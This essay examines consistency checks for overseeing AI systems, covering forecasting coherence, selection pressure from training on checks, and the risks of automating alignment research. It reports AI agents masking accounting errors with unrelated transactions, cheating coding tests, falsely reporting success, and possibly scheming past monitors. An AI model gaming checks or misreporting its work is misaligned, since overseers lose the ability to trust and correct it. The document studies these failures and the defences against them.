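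It's less clear that these violations are faults in the program. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier study of Stockfish, another superhuman engine, and concluded that such tests are not yet an effective way to find faults in it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) explains that the earlier study had used shallow searches, and that Stockfish was much more consistent when it searched deeper. Two different scores for equivalent positions can't both be right, but a score from a brief search is only an estimate and is usually a little off. The size of a violation therefore matters more here than it does for a ledger that fails to balance.

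Hu and colleagues gave similar tests to six language models from 2025. When they rotated pawnless positions by half a turn, no model gave the original and rotated positions scores within three pawns' worth of each other in more than 10.6% of the 500 pairs. In many answers, the models rejected the rotated position as illegal, and in 818 of these they reported an extra king that wasn't there. On four other kinds of test, the models ranked in the same order by consistency as by agreement with Stockfish, except that the top two swapped places. If that pattern held generally, an overseer could use consistency to compare systems without knowing any of the right answers.

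### Betting against a forecaster

Forecasting is a good way to test this idea because the right answers eventually become known. Suppose a forecaster gives both an event and its opposite a 60% chance, and will bet at those odds. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth one euro if the event happens, and 60 cents for a ticket worth one euro if it doesn't. The two tickets cost 1.20 euros and exactly one of them pays out, so the forecaster loses 20 cents whatever happens.

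A set of bets like this is called a *Dutch book*. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that nobody can make a Dutch book against a finite set of forecasts if and only if the forecasts are *coherent*, meaning that they all fit a single probability distribution.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used guaranteed profit to measure how inconsistent a forecaster is. In their version, a trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ receives log(p′/p) if the event happens and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. Against the forecaster above, the trader's best choice is to move both prices from 0.6 to 0.5. One of the two events happens and the other doesn't, so the profit is always

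log(0.5/0.6) + log(0.5/0.4) = −0.182 + 0.223 = 0.041.

Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure, which is roughly the profit from forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite. The logarithm gives more weight to errors near 0% or 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% are also ten points away from totaling 100%, but they give a profit of 0.057, because the first implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen, which is eleven times the 1% chance given by the second.

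They tested language models with ten rules of this kind and compared the violations with each model's *Brier score*, the average squared difference between its probabilities and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate:

| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
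|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "A or B" is at least as likely as either, and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| "A and B" is at most as likely as either, and not too small | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| "A" times "B if A" equals "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The differences may arise partly because some rules are easy to satisfy without knowing anything. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten. It fails the rule in the fifth row, for example, because half of 50% is 25%, not 50%. The three rules it fails are the three that correlated best with accuracy on the news questions.

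Part of the overall correlation arises because better models do better at most things. But the models' error rates on a general knowledge test correlated less strongly with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38.

### What later tests found

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models with questions about the next day's return on a stock. Instead of checking one rule at a time, they computed the largest profit that anyone could guarantee by betting on any combination of 14 related answers. In one case a model gave these probabilities for the return, measured in standard deviations:

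- between −1 and 0: 40.00%
- between 0 and 1: 38.33%
- between −1 and 1: 81.67%

Any two of these can be true together, but the first two add up to 78.33%, so the three form a minimal conflicting set.

The guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 to 0.199, a factor of about 100, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91. This result is stronger than the earlier evidence, but it comes from one narrow kind of question, and some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training. The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, ahead of newer and more capable models such as Claude Fable 5.

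Coherence also depended heavily on whether Andrews and Sarkar asked their questions separately or together. They normally asked each one in a separate conversation, as different users would. When they asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 at once, the inconsistency almost disappeared. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) similarly reports that coherence violations were frequent across conversations, but that stronger models gave mostly coherent answers within one. An overseer looking for mistakes should therefore ask each question separately, because a model that can see all the questions can make its answers fit each other without knowing more about the stock.

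Training for accuracy doesn't improve every kind of consistency. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a small model on forecasting questions reduced violations of the "A and B" rule by 75% but increased violations of the rule about opposites by 46%.

### Making forecasts consistent

Correcting an inconsistency is harder than finding it. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of forecasts that a candidate has a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Winning by at least 5% implies winning by at least 1%, so it can't be more likely. The nearest coherent forecasts are 45% for both.

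This change reduces the total squared error whatever happens. If the candidate loses, for example, the total falls from 0.41 to 0.405. But the error on the first question alone rises from 0.16 to about 0.20, so someone who wanted only that answer is worse off. This helps explain why Paleka and colleagues saw no reliable gain in accuracy when they repaired a model's forecasts in a similar way. They scored only the original question, not the related ones they had added to find inconsistencies.

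Yuan and colleagues instead trained a small model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them. They compared several methods on forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of rules about totals |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |
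| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained model, not rewarded for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Trained model, without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |

The trained model was more accurate and more consistent, but the last two rows suggest that these gains had different causes. Removing the reward for consistency did not significantly change accuracy. Hiding the reasoning removed most of the gain in accuracy but left most of the gain in consistency. GPT-5.1 made its forecasts perfectly consistent when asked to, but they became less accurate.

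### A coherent forecaster that is badly wrong

A forecaster can even be perfectly coherent and worse than useless. Take a good weather forecaster and exchange "rain" and "dry" in every question before it answers:

| Question | Good forecaster | Swapped forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Rain on Saturday? | 80% | 20% |
| Rain on Sunday? | 70% | 30% |
| Rain on both days? | 60% | 10% |
| Rain on at least one day? | 90% | 40% |
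| Rain on Sunday if it rains on Saturday? | 75% | 50% |

The swapped forecaster satisfies every rule. For example, 20% plus 30% equals 40% plus 10%, and half of 20% is 10%. Nobody can make a Dutch book against it, because its answers fit a probability distribution, namely the good forecaster's with the labels exchanged. But if the good forecaster's probabilities are right, the swapped forecaster's expected Brier score on the first two questions is 0.445, compared with 0.185 for the good forecaster and 0.25 for always answering 50%.

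Asking more questions of this kind wouldn't help. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) notes that once a set of answers passes de Finetti's test, no other test of rationality can fault them, although the beliefs behind them may be terrible. Exposing the swapped forecaster requires outside information, and a few weeks of actual weather would be enough.

Comparing different forecasters or experts has a similar limit. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) uses disagreements between experts to rule out some of their possible scores on a test with no answer key. If two experts answer ten yes-or-no questions and disagree on four, they have made at least four mistakes between them, so they can't both have got nine right. But they may both be wrong on all six questions where they agree.

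### Putting things in order

Consistency is particularly simple to test for questions about order. If a model's answers put A before B, B before C, and C before A, they form a cycle and at least one is wrong. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked 12 models to compare dates, places and family relationships, and estimated what share of the answers would have to change to remove every cycle. For one set of 20 items to be ordered in time, that share was 3.7% for DeepSeek-R1, 4.2% for GPT-4o and 63.7% for a small model with 7 billion parameters. None of the 12 models was consistent on every task, though newer models probably do better.

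This check catches some errors much more easily than others. If a model orders all 190 pairs of twenty items correctly except that it puts the tenth item before the third, the wrong answer forms a cycle with each of the six items in between. But if its only mistake is to swap the third and fourth items, there is no cycle, because the answers still describe a possible order. A model is probably most likely to confuse neighbouring items, so the check misses the most likely single mistakes. It would also accept a completely reversed timeline. Lin and colleagues make the same point with a consistent "world" in which every country is at the North Pole.

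### Whether a moral contradiction is an error

Legal and moral questions are harder, because people may disagree about the right answer even when they know all the facts. A check can still work if they agree on how two answers should compare. For example, people who disagree about when to grant bail can still agree that an extra crime shouldn't help a suspect get it. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again after making each suspect's criminal record better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail at first but granted it when the record was worse.

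Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for contradictions in models' moral reasoning. They told three small open models to reason within one ethical school, which was deontology (judging actions by rules), utilitarianism (judging them by their consequences) or virtue ethics (looking at the character of the person acting). For each scenario and school, they asked three versions of a question, translated the responses into logical statements with the help of another AI system and human annotators, and compared them in pairs. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost zero to 78%.

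Whether these contradictions are errors in the same sense as Leela's depends partly on whether moral questions have true answers. Fluri and colleagues assume that a true answer exists, even if nobody knows it. If moral truths exist, "you must lie here" and "you must not lie here" can't both be true of the same case. If they don't, neither statement is false, but a person given both still can't follow the advice.

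Asking a model to reason within one school of ethics avoids some of this difficulty, because a response can misapply utilitarianism whether or not utilitarianism is correct. But a school may not settle a case. For example, virtue ethics values both honesty and kindness, and two people who apply it carefully may weigh them differently.

The relation P is also harder to establish. The rules of chess determine whether two positions are equivalent, but deciding whether two moral cases are equivalent is itself a moral judgment. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wouldn't push someone in front of it to save the same five. This is inconsistent if only the number of deaths matters, but not if it also matters how a person dies. Nokhiz and colleagues kept the underlying situation fixed but varied the question to bring out slightly different moral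 tensions, so some of the contradictions they counted may be reasonable responses to different questions.

The clearest cases are those where only irrelevant wording changes. If a model answers that a lie is forbidden, then answers that the same lie is required when the question is reworded, its answer depends on something that no ethical school considers relevant. But a model that always answered "do whatever your employer says" would pass this test.

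## What happens when a system is selected for passing the checks

A model that gives every moral question the same answer can pass a consistency check by accident. Training reinforces whatever passes, so it can make such faulty behaviour more common. The damage depends partly on how many faulty outputs pass the checks before training starts.

### How many accepted outputs are correct

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are correct. A check accepts all the correct outputs and catches 90% of the 900 faulty ones. That leaves 90 faulty outputs among the 190 that pass, so only 53% of the accepted outputs are correct. The figure is low because the system makes so many mistakes. If 900 of the outputs had been correct, 99% of those that passed the same check would have been correct.

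A second check that catches 90% of whatever the first one missed leaves 9 faulty outputs and raises the share to 92%. But this assumes that the two checks miss errors independently, and some errors may escape every check. Suppose that no available check can detect the errors in 45 of the faulty outputs (5%), and that each check still catches 90% of the faulty outputs overall:

| Number of checks | Faulty outputs that pass, independent checks | Share correct | Faulty outputs that pass, 5% undetectable | Share correct |
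|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 10% | 900 | 10% |
| 1 | 90 | 53% | 90 | 53% |
| 2 | 9 | 92% | 47 | 68% |
| 3 | 1 | 99% | 45 | 69% |

More checks of this kind can't raise the share of correct outputs above 100/145, or 69%. The overseer may not notice, because the third check rejects only two more outputs, which could also happen if nearly all the remaining outputs were correct.

### Why training on the checks makes this worse

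*Selection pressure* is the tendency of training on a check, or keeping only the outputs that pass it, to favour errors the check can't detect. Suppose a developer rewards the system above whenever an output passes every check. The system gets the same reward for each of the 100 correct outputs and each of the 45 with undetectable errors. If training makes both kinds more common by the same factor, nearly every output will eventually pass, and 69% will be correct.

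That is a big improvement on 10%, so training on a check can be worthwhile. But almost a third of the outputs are still faulty, and the checks no longer reject anything. Before training, the checks could catch most of the system's errors.

On a harder task, most of the outputs that pass can be faulty. If only one output in 1,000 is correct and about 50 have undetectable errors, then about 50 of the 51 rewarded outputs are faulty, and training mostly teaches the system to make those errors. Asking for new attempts until one passes has a similar effect without any training, since the attempt that passes probably has an undetectable error.

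### Books that balance for the wrong reason

An agent can also respond to a check during a single task if it can see that the check has failed and try again. In July 2025 Penrose, a team of AI researchers in New York, published AccountingBench, in which models kept a real software company's books for a year. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of those calculated by human accountants, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025). Their errors then accumulated, and the balances ended up off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

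Penrose reported that when balances disagreed, models used unrelated transactions to make them match. This leaves the original mistake in the books, adds another, and removes the discrepancy that would have led an accountant to look for them. To do this, the models needed only a goal of making the balances agree and enough freedom to reach it in the wrong way, not training on this particular check.

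Other bookkeeping errors never cause a discrepancy. A bakery's books still balance if the owner records an oven repair as new equipment, and models make many mistakes of this kind. Public Accountant reports that Digits, which sells AI accounting software, tested models on 17,792 real transactions. None of the 19 general-purpose models put more than 70% of them in the right category.

Those models are now more than a year old, but AI bookkeeping still needs supervision. In DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026), no model scored above 85% on a set of accounting tasks. DualEntry sells accounting software, so it may benefit from a result that makes general-purpose models look inadequate.

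FinBalance, a newer benchmark, includes a check that is harder to satisfy by adjusting totals. Models turn source documents into bookkeeping entries and then report a balance sheet, and the researchers rebuild the sheet from the entries. PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation* reports significant gaps between the reported and rebuilt sheets. An overseer could run this check on any AI bookkeeper's work, though it wouldn't reveal an oven repair recorded in the wrong account.

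### Held-back and newly drawn checks

A developer can keep some checks out of training and use them only to measure the result. If a system passes 98% of the checks it trained on but only 70% of similar held-back checks, it has probably learned something specific to the first set. The held-back checks remain useful only as long as nobody uses them to choose between systems, for example by training twenty versions and releasing the one with the best held-back score.

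Drawing new checks each time avoids this problem. In Freivalds' test for matrix products, the checker picks its random numbers after the program has given its answer. A program can store the right answers for fifty known restaurant bills, but not for bills that somebody makes up later. But new bills won't reveal an error that the program and the property share, such as leaving out the service charge.

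In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) measured how much held-back tests add. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems with some of the tests for each, and secretly held back 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem. The agents could easily cheat, for example by producing the expected answers to the visible tests without solving the problem. The researchers also counted *heuristic solutions*, which work for many inputs but don't solve the problem in general.

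On the 145 problems with unambiguous tests, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, passed all the visible tests 70 times. The paper's percentages correspond to these counts:

| Type of solution | Passed the visible tests | Also passed the held-back tests |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate and correct | 61 | 61 |
| Legitimate attempt, but wrong | 2 | 0 |
| Cheated | 1 | 0 |
| Heuristic | 6 | 3 |
| Share correct | 87% | 95% |

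The held-back tests caught six of the nine bad solutions. The other three were heuristics, which the tests missed because the held-back and visible tests came from the same collection, and it had too few inputs on which the heuristics fail. A test written by someone else, or generated to find such inputs, might have caught them.

Gabor and colleagues had more success with AI judges, which read each program alongside its problem and decided whether it was a genuine solution. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no errors, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. But the two agents being judged had cheated on only four of these problems, and a judge that misses one cheat in five would still catch all four about 41% of the time. Contest programs are also short, and they note that other researchers found judges much less reliable on large codebases.

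Cheating was far more common on problems with faulty tests. For nine of the problems, the tests contained a mistake or accepted only one of several valid answers, so a correct program could fail. Each of the three agents tested cheated on two to four of these nine problems, and on at most three of the other 145. Nine problems is a small sample, but the difference is large and has an obvious explanation. When a check rejects correct answers, cheating may be the only way to pass. Adding stricter checks can therefore increase the selection pressure toward cheating if some of them reject correct answers.

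### Rewards for coding agents

The agents in *EvilGenie* had already finished training, whereas *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) studies what happens during training. The team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, trained a model to fix problems in real software projects and rewarded it when each project's tests passed. The team had already removed some obvious ways for the model to find the answers.

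The team then looked for remaining shortcuts. In about 4% of runs, the model retrieved an existing solution instead of working one out, and those runs passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. The reward therefore slightly favoured looking up the answer. Most other shortcuts, such as tampering with the tests, were associated with lower pass rates, probably in part because the team had made them harder to exploit.

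To counter this, the team added a monitor that examines everything the model does during a run, not just the final code, and lowers the reward for suspicious behaviour. After each stage of training, an AI reviewer read a sample of runs to look for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list. The results below are averages over three benchmarks:

| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
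|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no shortcut detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests, shortcut detected | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All runs that passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The bottom row is the sum of the other two. An overseer who looked only at the test results would have chosen the model trained without the monitor, even though it solved far fewer problems legitimately. During that model's training, the pass rate could keep rising while the share of legitimate solutions fell sharply.

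Part of the gain from 40.2% to 60.5% may not be real, because the team counted shortcuts with the same monitor it had used in training. If the model learned shortcuts that the monitor can't recognise, the top row counts them as legitimate solutions. The AI reviewer makes this less likely, since it read successful runs to find new tricks. But a better test would use a second monitor that wasn't used in training, for the same reason that developers hold back tests.

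In other experiments by the Qwen Team, the model built web pages. When a judge scored the pages' code and screenshots, the model learned to get higher scores by writing longer and longer code. This didn't happen when the judge scored what the pages did as a program clicked through them in a browser.

For larger projects, the team used an AI evaluator that writes its own tests. At first it mostly tested individual functions, so a project could get a good score even if its parts didn't work together. After the team told it to test the whole project as well, it picked the best of several candidates 64% of the time, up from 58%. The average loss in quality stayed about the same, though, so its wrong picks must have become slightly worse.

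The team concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective" as models become more capable. This seems right for checks that only approximate what people want, including most software tests. Freivalds' test is an exception, because its guarantee holds however capable the system that produced the answer is. Where people can't specify everything they want, the developer has to keep finding and closing the gaps in the checks.

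### Whether honesty is the easiest way to pass

So far, more capable systems have seemed likely to find more errors that the checks can't detect. But there is also an argument that, with enough checks, telling the truth becomes the easiest way to pass. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed testing this on questions that people can't check.

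The example is a model that has learned to predict both English and French text. Its overseers know only English. With a dictionary and a grammar book, they can check the model's answers about French words and grammar, but they can't tell whether it is right about a speaker's tone. The model presumably knows a lot about tone, because tone helps to predict what comes next. It may still not give accurate answers about it. The argument that it would, which Christiano developed in the post and the discussion below it, goes roughly as follows:

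1. Overseers can train the model to answer accurately wherever they can check the answers.
2. Elsewhere, they can still reject answers that can't be right. If they ask whether a speaker is angry or sad, a definition of the word "colère" is no answer. They can also ask about the same phrase in several contexts and compare the answers.
3. Every added check rules out more ways of answering. Eventually only those that would pass any number of checks are left.
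4. Very few are left, and they differ sharply from each other. One is to report what the model knows, and another is to deceive people convincingly.
5. Looking fully coherent takes a lot of work. The model has to understand what people mean by the words in each question and how the answers should relate to each other. A model that has learned all this may find it easier to report what it knows than to maintain a false account.
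6. Training tends to find whatever is easiest to learn, so it may well produce the honest model.

Christiano made this argument tentatively and thought the picture in the fourth step was too optimistic if taken literally. *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* gives the French experiment about a 50% chance of a strong positive result.

A commenter objected to the fourth step, arguing that there may be many models, at every point between complete honesty and complete deception, that are coherent but often wrong. Training for plausibility would then mostly make the remaining errors harder to spot. Christiano replied that nobody had really tried it, since earlier attempts had not even involved asking several questions about the same text and comparing the answers.

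The forecasting experiments by Yuan and colleagues are closer to such a test, and rewarding consistency did not significantly improve accuracy in them. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because they rewarded consistency with a few simple rules, whereas the argument is about any number of checks.

The first step of the argument deals with coherent but false accounts, such as that of the weather forecaster that swaps "rain" and "dry". These accounts would fail on the questions people can check. To pass, the forecaster would have to answer those questions honestly and swap the labels only in the others. That takes extra work, as the argument predicts, but perhaps not much if the model can tell which questions people can check.

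A more serious problem is that a model could learn to give the answers its overseers would find most believable. These would be true on questions the overseers can check and would match their expectations on the rest, and those expectations may be fairly consistent with each other. The model wouldn't have to invent a false world. It would only have to predict what its overseers believe, which training on human approval teaches anyway.

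This model even has an advantage when the overseers are mistaken. The French phrase "C'est malin" literally means "that's clever", but people often say it sarcastically to someone who has done something stupid. Christiano suggested comparing the model's claims about tone with the literal meaning and penalising claims that seem too implausible. Overseers with only a dictionary might then reject the true answer, that the speaker is annoyed, and accept the false one, that the speaker is impressed. A check that raises false alarms rewards the wrong behaviour, as the faulty programming tests did.

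### An experiment that could separate the two

The honest model and the fitted one give the same answers to most questions, so a high average score wouldn't distinguish them. An experiment needs questions on which the overseers are wrong and somebody else knows the truth. In the French example, overseers who know only English would do the training, and bilingual graders would sort the test questions and mark the answers:

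| Question | Honest model | Model fitted to the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers can check the answer | right | right |
| Overseers can't check it, but would guess right | right | right |
| Overseers can't check it and would guess wrong | right | wrong |

Only the last row separates the two. The researchers would also have to confirm that the model knows the answer, because an honest model can be wrong through ignorance. They could check by asking it to continue the conversation. If it predicts that the other person apologises after "C'est malin", it has understood the sarcasm.

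In a second version, the researchers would train two copies of the model, each with its own group of overseers, and the two groups would hold different mistaken beliefs about French. Honest copies would agree with each other, while fitted copies would repeat their own overseers' mistakes. The researchers could then add more plausibility checks and train again. If Christiano's argument is right, accuracy in the last row should rise as the checks become more demanding. If the fitted account is right, the model will pass more checks but still get those questions wrong.

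French may be too easy a test, because the internet is full of honest explanations of French that a model can imitate. *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* raises this concern and suggests other tests, such as asking a model that plays the computer game StarCraft, but has read nothing about it, to explain what is happening in a game. Expert players could still grade its explanations. Nobody could fill in the last row of the table for questions that no person can answer, so overseers would have to rely on what they had learned from easier cases.

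## Tasks whose quality cannot be written down as constraints

A bilingual grader can mark a model's answers about French, but for some tasks, no expert's verdict would settle whether an answer is right. A *hard-to-judge task* has no agreed test of success, and people have a record of judging it badly. A task must meet both conditions to count. Recognising a bus in a photograph has no written test, but people almost never get it wrong, so they can correct a model by looking at its answers. People often misjudge long proofs, but a proof assistant can check them. One task that meets both conditions is deciding what today's experiments imply about an AI system that nobody has deployed yet.

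Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, depends on many decisions like that. In May 2026, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argued in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that handing this research to AI agents could therefore end in disaster, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it.

### How sound papers can add up to a wrong assessment

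In the plan they examine, people and today's agents study the next agent and estimate the probability that it is *scheming*, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys that agent, which then helps to assess its successor. One overconfident assessment could therefore let a scheming agent help assess the next one.

Researchers can't safely put an agent in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results carry over. If people make that judgement badly, agents trained on their approval will learn to make it badly too. In physics, such errors tend to come out eventually. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an "aether", until Michelson and Morley's experiments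 in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to give it up. In alignment research, the error may come out when a dangerous system is deployed.

Human research contains errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' errors to be harder to find. Training on approval also selects for mistakes that reviewers miss. Agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested what the test is about. They can produce more papers than anyone has time to review, and some of their arguments may eventually be too unfamiliar for people to follow.

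On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These failures were easy to catch because the testers knew the tasks were impossible, so they are good evidence that agents will misreport their work but weaker evidence that reviewers will miss it.

An assessment can also be wrong even if every paper it relies on is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that an agent isn't scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how agents behave. To illustrate the effect with made-up numbers, suppose that an agent that isn't scheming always passes the papers' tests. If the theory is right, a scheming agent passes each test with probability 1/2, independently of the others. There is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent passes every test.

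Each paper can then correctly report that a scheming agent had a 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55 chance of passing. A reader who treats ten papers as independent multiplies ten of these figures together and gets 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.0025. But the papers share a single doubt about the theory, so the right figure is

0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101.

If the reader started with a 50% chance that the agent is scheming, and it passes every test, the results are:

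| Papers | Chance of scheming, papers treated as independent | Chance of scheming, shared doubt counted once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 9.2% |
| 30 | about 2 in 100 million | 9.1% |

More papers like these cannot bring the correct figure below 9.1%, however many are written. A study that confirmed the theory, combined with the ten papers already written, would bring it down to about 0.1%.

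Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, for example when two papers use the same technique. It is harder to spot those that come from the weights and training data shared by the agents that wrote the papers, or from biases shared by the people who reviewed them. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of papers can depend on each other even if no two of them are correlated, so comparing papers in pairs isn't enough. The dependence can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to influence its own training, every paper that assumed agents couldn't fails at once.

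### Whether readers will discount unreliable work

One reply to the paper is that people already trust delegated work less than their own. They will know that some AI-written research is bad without knowing which, so it will change their minds less. A million such papers might change their views only as much as a few thousand human-written papers would. On this view, the main problem is slow progress.

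This seems right about how careful readers behave, but how they apply the discount matters. Suppose a reader distrusts the papers above and counts each as much weaker evidence, using 0.8 instead of 0.55. After ten papers, the reader puts the chance of scheming at 9.7%, close to the correct 9.2%. After thirty, the same discount gives 0.12%, which is far too low. Discounting each paper separately can't make up for a doubt that applies to all of them once there are enough papers, and agents can write many. The reader needs to limit how much the whole collection can prove, which requires knowing roughly which doubts apply to all the papers.

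Discounting everything equally also wastes the good work. If readers could easily find out which parts of an assessment are sound, they could distrust only the rest.

### What a program can check in a safety assessment

Suppose an assessment of a new agent contains these five statements:

| Statement | What a program can check | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lied in 12 of 4,000 test conversations (0.3%) | Recount the labels in the logs and recompute the percentage | Whether each conversation has the right label |
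| There is a 3% chance that it is scheming, and a 5% chance that it is scheming and will evade monitoring | The second can't exceed the first, so at least one figure is wrong | What the chances really are |
| Six separate studies support this | Trace each study to its data and find, say, that two used the same transcripts | Whether the studies share an assumption that none of them states |
| The tests covered all 40 planned situations | Compare the plan with the logs | Whether the plan includes the situations that matter |
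| An agent this honest in tests will be honest in use | Nothing | All of it |

These checks are worth running. The error in the second row is a real contradiction that readers could easily miss if the two figures were in different chapters. Finding the reused transcripts prevents someone from counting the same evidence twice. Engineers who verify self-driving cars and similar machines have made a related point in reply to Bowkis and colleagues. They already measure whether tests cover a list of relevant situations, and they have methods for finding situations missing from it, though those methods can't establish that the list is complete.

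But fewer checks are available for the tasks near the bottom of the table, where the stakes are higher. Checking for coherence doesn't help with the ten papers either, because a reader who arrives at 0.25% and one who arrives at 9.2% can both be coherent if they make different assumptions about how the papers are related. A program can calculate the probability for any set of dependencies that somebody has written down. Bowkis and colleagues point to a proposal to map the dependencies in safety arguments with Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of each claim depends on others, but somebody still has to think of a dependency before it can go into the diagram.

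John Wentworth argues that the properties that are easy to verify don't usually include all the ones people care about. A buyer can see straight away that a chair has a backrest and no sharp edges, but someone whose neck hurts after a day at a desk may take months to realise that the screen is at the wrong height. Wentworth expects the same problem in alignment research, where people who outsource the work will get results that have all the easily checked properties but lack some of the necessary ones.

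The usual reply is that people benefit greatly from partial checks. They buy watertight bottles and working computers that they could not make themselves, and they would be worse off if they couldn't test even the obvious properties. Checks on an assessment likewise remove many bad outputs, and a reviewer who doesn't have to recompute percentages has more time for the last row of the table.

Wentworth's claim and this reply are compatible. The quality of the outputs that pass depends on what share of the faulty ones fail a check, as the calculation of pass rates showed, and in alignment research nobody knows that share. The danger is greatest when a reader sees that an output passed every check and concludes that someone has also examined the part no program can check.

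### Metrics, experiments and argument

Some judgements in the right-hand column are much easier than others. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people can evaluate it:

- *Number-go-up* research asks whether a clear metric improved. Much of the work on making AI systems more capable is like this.
- *Normal science* asks whether a result is interesting, whether a hypothesis fits the data and makes new predictions, and whether the mathematics is right. Biology and physics are typical examples.
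- *Conceptual research* is work where neither experiments nor formal methods help much, and people have to rely on "just thinking about it". Philosophy and predictions about the distant future belong here, and people have a weak record of reaching agreement on them.

Work on honesty can fall under any of the three. A number can show whether an agent now lies less on a benchmark. New experiments can test the scientific hypothesis that training made it more honest, rather than only better at recognising benchmarks. It is a largely conceptual question whether an agent that is honest while people can correct it would stay honest once they couldn't, since nobody can run that experiment safely.

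Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science and that people should be fairly optimistic about evaluating it. AI systems could then do an enormous amount of this research, including experiments on how to evaluate conceptual work.

A critic objected that normal science depends on conceptual insight too. The critic had found two very different figures, about 1 and 10 milliseconds, for how long cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals. Repeating either experiment would only have confirmed its figure. According to the critic, one method rested on a false assumption and didn't measure reabsorption at all. But Carlsmith defines the categories by how people can evaluate a finding, not by the thinking needed to reach it. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions. Researchers can probably also test whether one of the two methods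 measures the wrong thing.

The critic's more troubling point is that a researcher can usually confirm an omission that an AI reviewer reports in a paper, but has no similar way to check a report that nothing is missing.

### Where AI researchers already do well

When a metric exists, AI agents can now do useful alignment research. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten measurable faults to reduce in small open models, including deception, flattery and invented facts. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on a single processor, and saw the scores. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

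(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would therefore get 0.5. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores, which is zero if any score is zero, so they couldn't neglect one benchmark to do well on another.

In all ten cases, the best method for each fault also beat the untrained model on a held-back benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly persisted when another AI system invented new scenarios to provoke the fault. Using several benchmarks mattered because methods tuned to only one didn't generalise.

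Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 researchers with experience of these faults, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which the researchers submitted ideas. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150.

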